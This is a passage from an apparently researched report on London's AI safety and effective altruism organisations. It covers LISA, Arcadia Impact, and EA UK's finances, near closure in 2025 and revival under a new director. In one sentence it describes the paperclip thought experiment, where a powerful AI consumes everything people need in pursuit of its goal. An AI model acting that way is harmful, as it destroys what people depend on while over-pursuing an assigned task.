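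Arcadia also ran an office that people could apply to join, and two AI safety projects: LASR Labs, a research programme, and Safe AI London, which built up the local community. In October 2024 Open Philanthropy gave Arcadia £1,256,600 for all this work, according to Longterm Wiki's *Arcadia Impact*. LISA received almost exactly the same amount five months later, but Arcadia's grant also had to cover student groups and other causes.

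Arcadia and LISA were partners as much as rivals, since LISA housed LASR Labs. A student could go from a university group to LASR Labs and then look for a research post at another organisation in the same building. The division of work was less obvious to outsiders. When Arcadia Impact announced its new name, a reader asked how it was related to LISA because they wanted to know where to send a friend who worked on AI safety. The names were also confusing, since LISA's legal name is Safe AI London Ltd.

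AI Governance Talks drew about 100 people per event, more than a careers adviser could see in weeks. AI governance covers laws, company policies and international agreements, so the talks suited people whose interests were not mainly technical. But people at a talk spend most of it listening to the speaker, and few newcomers to EA London's talks had come back. The talks probably did more to inform people than to introduce them to each other, unless the organisers left plenty of time afterwards.

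The Paperclip Club met at Newspeak House, an events venue in east London for people interested in politics and technology. Its name presumably refers to a well-known thought experiment in which a powerful AI, told to make paperclips, uses up everything people need to make more paperclips. People could discuss AI safety at the club without having a job in the field or a desk at LISA. Neither the club nor AI Governance Talks is known to have tracked what its attendees did next.

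EA Global London was for people already committed to effective altruism, whatever their cause. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the conference and selects its attendees, who spend much of the weekend in one-to-one meetings they arrange themselves. Someone interested in AI safety could meet several possible employers or collaborators, including people from abroad, in two or three days. Keeping in touch afterwards is harder, and LISA has helped run a session for that purpose with more than 50 guests.

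AI safety researchers have also begun to hold large gatherings of their own in London. FAR AI's workshop there in March 2026 drew more than 200 researchers, policymakers and practitioners, according to *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). Its sessions covered how to look inside AI models, supervise systems that may outperform people, and govern AI. At EA Global, specialists have to find each other among people working on malaria or animal welfare. They don't have to do this at a workshop like FAR AI's, though EA Global would be more useful to someone still deciding between causes.

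### EA UK's guide to London

EA UK's clearest tie to these places was a guide for people new to effective altruism in Britain. The version updated in August 2024 said that London had no single main EA community and directed readers to LISA in Shoreditch and to Conjecture, the AI safety company, near London Bridge. It also mentioned Arcadia's support for the four university groups, which by then had about 20 volunteer organisers. The professional groups it listed were a technology group that met every month or two and a finance group that met every few months.

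Writing the guide was a sensible job for a small charity that could not pay for an office like LISA's. Newcomers are unlikely to know the difference between LISA and Arcadia, as the reader's question showed. A short guide could save them a wasted application, and could direct a student to a university group and an experienced researcher to LISA. But the guide only publicised organisations that other people had built, and there is no count of how many readers followed its advice.

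No account of LISA's founding mentions a role for EA London or EA UK. Neither appears in the testimonials or among the funders, and none of LISA's founders or early advisers is known to have joined through either. They may still have had some indirect influence. Fox and colleagues wrote that LISA attracted its first residents by word of mouth, without advertising, and some of the people who told others about it may have met through EA London.

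## EA UK's near closure and new start, 2025 to 2026

EA UK shrank while London's AI safety organisations were taking on staff and space. Its spending fell from about £240,000 in the year to March 2023 to £77,000 in the year to March 2025, according to Charity Commission figures. Its income that year was £136,000, so it was not short of money, although some of it was Centre for Effective Altruism funding for later periods.

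The trustees of Effective Altruism UK reported two employees, both in London, and about 25 volunteers. Of the £77,000 it spent, the charity gave £3,000 to SoGive, which researches how effective charities are, and paid out about £9,300 on behalf of a project that advises effective altruist organisations on governance. That left roughly £65,000 for community work.

The trustees later made a rough estimate of how staff and volunteers had spent their time. One-to-ones took the largest share, at 30%, followed by events and programmes at 20%. The newsletter and other communications took 15%, as did strategy and administration. Keeping up with research and supporting sub-communities took 10% each. In Hilton's funded year one-to-ones had taken at most 1%, so the charity had moved towards the introductions that Nash favoured.

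The trustees' report did not mention AI. The closest it came was a line about advertising jobs at organisations "reducing global catastrophic risks", a phrase that normally includes risks from AI. The report understates the charity's involvement. In its April 2025 newsletter, EA UK (2025) advertised a hackathon at LISA on controlling AI systems, an online session on AI safety careers, vacancies at Apollo and Anthropic, and an AI fellowship in Cambridge. Two of the 13 London events in that issue were about AI. All of these opportunities and events came from other organisations, and more of the London listings were about global development than about AI.

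It is hard to tell what the one-to-ones achieved. The trustees promised details of how they measured impact, but in their account of the year's achievements they wrote only one sentence about EA UK's own work, stating that it "provided 1-1 coaching and organised events". EA UK's undated *Effective Altruism UK Theory of Change* proposed asking people for feedback three months and a year after a one-to-one, and asking effective altruist organisations whether EA UK had contributed to their hiring. Either set of answers could have shown whether EA UK helped anyone into AI safety work, but it does not appear to have published any.

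### Nash's case for closing

On 11 June 2025 the board advertised for a new director because the existing one was leaving. According to *EA UK is hiring a new Director!* (abrahamrowe, 2025), the new director would be the only employee, with at least nine months of funding, and would have to devise and carry out the strategy.

The next day Nash published a short post that began "We should shut down EA UK, change our mind". In *DavidNash's Quick takes* (DavidNash, 2025), he warned that the charity would probably close, despite the money it had left, unless a candidate suggested a compelling strategy. Effective altruism had done well in Britain, he argued, though he did not claim that EA UK had caused this. As a result, other organisations were already doing most of the obvious jobs:

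- The Centre for Effective Altruism ran EA Global London and the student summits.
- LISA and at least two other shared offices had room for more than 100 people.
- Arcadia Impact and the Centre for Effective Altruism supported student groups.
- Ambitious Impact, which trains people to start charities, helped new organisations to begin.
- Individual organisations mostly handled their own dealings with the media.

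Nash thought that a new director would need to understand all this and find a gap that nobody else was likely to fill. This is a demanding test, since two organisations can offer similar help and both be useful. But it is reasonable for a charity with money for one salary, because its counterfactual impact is small if people would have got the same help elsewhere.

Nash was writing about effective altruism in general, but his argument is stronger for AI safety than for most causes. A researcher could apply for a desk at LISA, a student could join a group that Arcadia supported, and a beginner could take BlueDot's course. EA UK could not have matched any of these on £65,000 a year. His argument is weaker for people who have left university, are not yet researchers and do not know these organisations exist. They need someone to tell them where to go, and this was not the main job of any organisation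 on his list.

### Arguments for keeping it

JDBauman made much the same point in a reply. People who discover effective altruism online rather than through a university group may have nobody to ask, so a first one-to-one could be especially valuable to them. JDBauman thought a gifted organiser who held a few hundred one-to-ones a year might justify an annual budget of "100k". If that meant pounds and the organiser held 300, each would cost about £330. A handful of real career changes might be worth that budget, but the trustees' report for 2024–25 gives neither the number of one-to-ones nor their results.

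Patrick Gruban, who had worked at EA Germany, replied that EA UK already seemed to hold its one-to-ones remotely, so an international organisation could do them for several countries with a single director, contact database and training programme for advisers. He suspected that some national groups continued out of habit rather than because anyone had chosen the right people for them to serve.

Much of this is right for AI safety. An adviser in Berlin is as able as one in London to explain what AI safety researchers do or judge whether an engineer is ready to apply for a job. Local knowledge matters more for practical questions, such as which office welcomes visitors or which upcoming events would suit a beginner. An international adviser could look up some of the answers if somebody in London kept a good calendar.

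Others wanted to preserve what existed. NickLaing asked how likely the community was to decline without a director. Kestrel suggested leaving EA UK so that volunteers could run it or restart it later, and noted that it received donations worth about 30% of its costs without any fundraising. That might pay for somebody part-time. Sarah Tyers, who was about to move to Britain, was the only person in the discussion to mention AI directly. Tyers proposed a network for lawyers because they influence AI regulation, among other things. This came closest to meeting Nash's test, since Tyers had read in EA UK's strategy that few lawyers were involved. However, the reason given there was that few had shown interest.

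### A director from AI safety

The board found a new director, Gergő Gáspár, who had recently moved to London. He started in January 2026, and EA UK announced his appointment in February. Gáspár studied psychology, and in 2019 he began organising a university effective altruism group in Budapest that grew into the national group EA Hungary. He founded AI Safety Hungary in 2022 and spent two years as part-time director of the European Network for AI Safety, which coordinates groups across the continent. He also co-founded Amplify, a marketing agency for organisations that recruit and train people for effective altruism and AI safety.

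No previous EA UK director had this much experience of AI safety organising. The board asked Gáspár to strengthen the effective altruism community as a whole, and didn't announce a move towards AI safety. It expected to hire one or two more people.

The charity's main source of money was also changing when he arrived. According to *Regional EA groups should incubate more* (2026), the Centre for Effective Altruism's Community Building Grants became a "grant only" programme early that year, and EA Funds, another grantmaker in the movement, took over choosing the recipients.

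Gáspár had set out his views on strategy in January, in *The Three Pillars* (gergo, 2026), which he wrote under his EA Forum username for organisers of both effective altruism and AI safety groups. He recommended that a group should:

1. run introductory courses to bring people in;
2. advise those who turn out to be talented and committed, and stay in touch after they find work;
3. introduce people whose goals and backgrounds fit.

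The second and third would have been familiar to Nash. The emphasis on courses was new, because EA London's 2019 strategy had moved away from teaching. Gáspár reckoned that for every 100 people who take an introductory course, between one and five eventually move into effective altruist or AI safety work, depending on how selective the course is. This is his general impression, not a study finding, and it doesn't separate out people who would have made the move without the course.

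Gáspár was sceptical of introductory talks because most people go home inspired and carry on as before. Hilton's attendance records support this. Gáspár also doubted that it was worth advertising career calls to complete newcomers, because they would have to learn much more before they could change career, and most don't sign up for a course afterwards. This weakens JDBauman's argument for hundreds of first-time one-to-ones. But he made an exception for people who get in touch on their own initiative, since they have usually read something already and are more committed.

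EA UK's calls mostly fit that exception. Gáspár explained in April, in *What does EA UK do?* (gergo, 2026), that people requested calls through the website or were referred by organisations such as 80,000 Hours. Some then received regular coaching and comments on their funding applications. He accepted that others also offered career advice, but thought people gained from speaking to more than one adviser. EA UK also held events for newcomers and planned to run fellowships, which in effective altruist groups are usually reading and discussion courses. He warned that the piece was not a strategy document and that EA UK was still experimenting.

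In August he tried to extend the introductions beyond people he already knew. In *Help newcomers navigate the EA landscape* (2026), he asked staff at effective altruist and AI safety organisations to take occasional calls from people who wanted to do similar work. Volunteers could choose how many calls to take and what kind of people to speak to. Callers would mainly be in Britain, but volunteers could live anywhere. This is partly in line with Gruban's point about remote calls, though EA UK would still choose whom to introduce. The scheme could be especially useful in AI safety if enough people working in the field volunteered, but no figures are available on how many did.

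Later that month, in *Knowing when to invest in people, and how much* (gergo, 2026), he argued that the help a programme offers should match a person's skills, goals and knowledge of the field. He thought a 12-week course was too much for a mid-career professional who had never come across AI safety. He also thought too few people helped newcomers find their way around the field, and that those who did were poorly advertised. That gap is a better answer to Nash's question about what was missing than anything in the 2025 discussion, and EA UK could fill it. But Gáspár did not present this as EA UK's plan, and an AI safety organisation such as LISA could do the same job.

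### The autumn conference

EA UK also helped bring a regional effective altruism conference back to Britain. EAGx conferences resemble EA Global, but local organisers choose the speakers and attendees, with money and support from the Centre for Effective Altruism. In February 2026 the Centre was planning one for September, provisionally named EAGxUK, "in coordination with EA UK", according to *Where should we hold EAGxUK 2026 (September)?*. One reader argued strongly for Manchester. In March Gergő Gáspár advertised for six part-time organisers to put on an event for hundreds of people.

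The organisers chose Oxford. The conference's website, *EAGxOxford 2026*, gives the dates as 25 to 27 September and lists AI safety, biosecurity, global health and animal welfare among the main subjects. It gives the cost of running EAGx and EA Global conferences as $500 to $2,000 per person, with EAGx at the lower end. Even at $500, a conference for 300 people would cost $150,000, well above EA UK's total spending in 2024–25, so EA UK could hardly have paid for it alone.

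People at these weekend conferences have about a dozen one-to-one meetings on average, according to the *EAGxOxford 2026* call for applications. Many attendees use them to find mentors, collaborators, funders or people to hire. The organisers do not appear to have published attendance figures or results for Oxford, and it is unclear how much of the work EA UK did after the planning stage.

### The London EA Events calendar

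EA UK's most regular service to AI safety in London is probably its events calendar. In March 2026 Gáspár revived EA UK's dormant page on Luma, a website for publishing and booking events, as London EA Events. It mainly lists events that other people organise, and those organisers still take the bookings and run the events. He explained in *The London EA Events Luma page is LIVE!* (gergo, 2026) that London had plenty of events but that they "often stay siloed", so people in one group did not hear what another was doing.

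In April EA UK had 16 events on the calendar:

| Organisers named | Events | Venue |
|---|---:|---|
| LISA | 2 | LISA |
| Joshua Landes, alone or with others | 3 | LISA |
| Lorenzo Fong Ponce, for the London Effective Giving Community and strategy sprints | 9 | A wine bar and a co-working space |
| London EA Events | 2 | Newspeak House |

Charitable giving had the most entries, but seven of its nine were the same monthly social, entered months ahead. Counting each repeated event once, the calendar had eight different events, five of them at LISA. Four of those five were plainly about AI: two hackathons, a film screening and a mixer for professionals. The fifth was a general social.

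EA UK ran at most two of the 16 events itself, and may have run none. The two possible ones are meetings of Ration Club, which are labelled "London EA Events". The label doesn't prove that EA UK ran them, because London EA Events' *EA Global* page has it too, and according to a note there, EA UK had copied that event over for visibility and the real organisers were handling applications.

Listing other people's events takes little work and is still useful if it reaches people who would have missed them, but the calendar doesn't measure whether it does. LISA advertises its own events, and some of the people who saw them on EA UK's page would have found them anyway. In June a reader who was sending the calendar to someone in AI safety suggested adding tags for different causes. Without tags, newcomers have to work out from the titles which events are about AI safety.

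### A possible route into AI safety

The newcomer meetup on 1 April 2026 may be an example of how these organisations work together. EA UK organised it with Impact First, whose contact, Alicia, had an Arcadia Impact email address. *London EA Newcomers Meetup (1st April)* invited students and professionals who were new to effective altruism or to London's community, and asked people who had been to five or more events not to come. The guests were Sudhanshu Kasewa of 80,000 Hours and Moneer Moukaddem of Successif, which coaches experienced professionals who want to move into AI safety. Impact First's *London Effective Altruism* page records that 24 people went.

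Suppose one of them was a software engineer with eight years' experience who had read about the risks from AI but knew nobody in the field. The engineer talks to Kasewa about which jobs exist and to Moukaddem about coaching, then follows a link on the meetup's page to the London EA Events calendar and finds LISA's mixer for professionals. The engineer gets a place, hears short talks about the field and meets several people who work in it. One of them suggests a training course, and a year later the engineer has a job testing AI models. This example is hypothetical, and nobody is known to have taken the whole route.

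EA UK helps to organise the meetup that begins this route, and its calendar connects the meetup to the mixer. LISA provides the mixer, and other organisations provide the coaching, training and job.

The engineer could easily drop out before reaching LISA. Someone worried about AI but indifferent to effective altruism might never go to a newcomers' meetup, or might go and spend the evening discussing another cause, such as malaria. The mixer had a waiting list, though its preference for outsiders would help. The mixer's talks concentrated on skills for jobs outside research, and LISA designed the natural next step, its *Saturday AI Safety Studio*, for "generalists, operators, and builders". An engineer who wanted to do technical research would need different advice, and a one-to-one with Gáspár could help by directing them to a course such as ARENA.

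Later obstacles are mostly beyond EA UK's control. In a comment on Gáspár's August post, Moneer of Successif wrote that some capable people cannot move because of visas and others need an income within one to three months. Successif could recommend fewer than a tenth of its strongest advisees for a recent set of senior operations jobs in places such as London and San Francisco, because the rest were unwilling to relocate. An engineer already living in London does not need to relocate but may still have to take a pay cut or spend months retraining.

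If the meetup did as well as Gáspár expects a course to do, its 24 guests would make about one career change at best, and that change might not be into AI safety. The meetup probably did worse, because it lasted only one evening. The engineer could also have found the mixer without EA UK. According to EA Tech London's *EA Tech + 80k Hours* page, Kasewa gave a talk on AI safety careers to 37 people at LISA's old office on 7 November, evidently in 2023. EA Tech London's volunteers had therefore brought a newcomer, an adviser from 80,000 Hours and LISA together more than two years earlier without needing a calendar.
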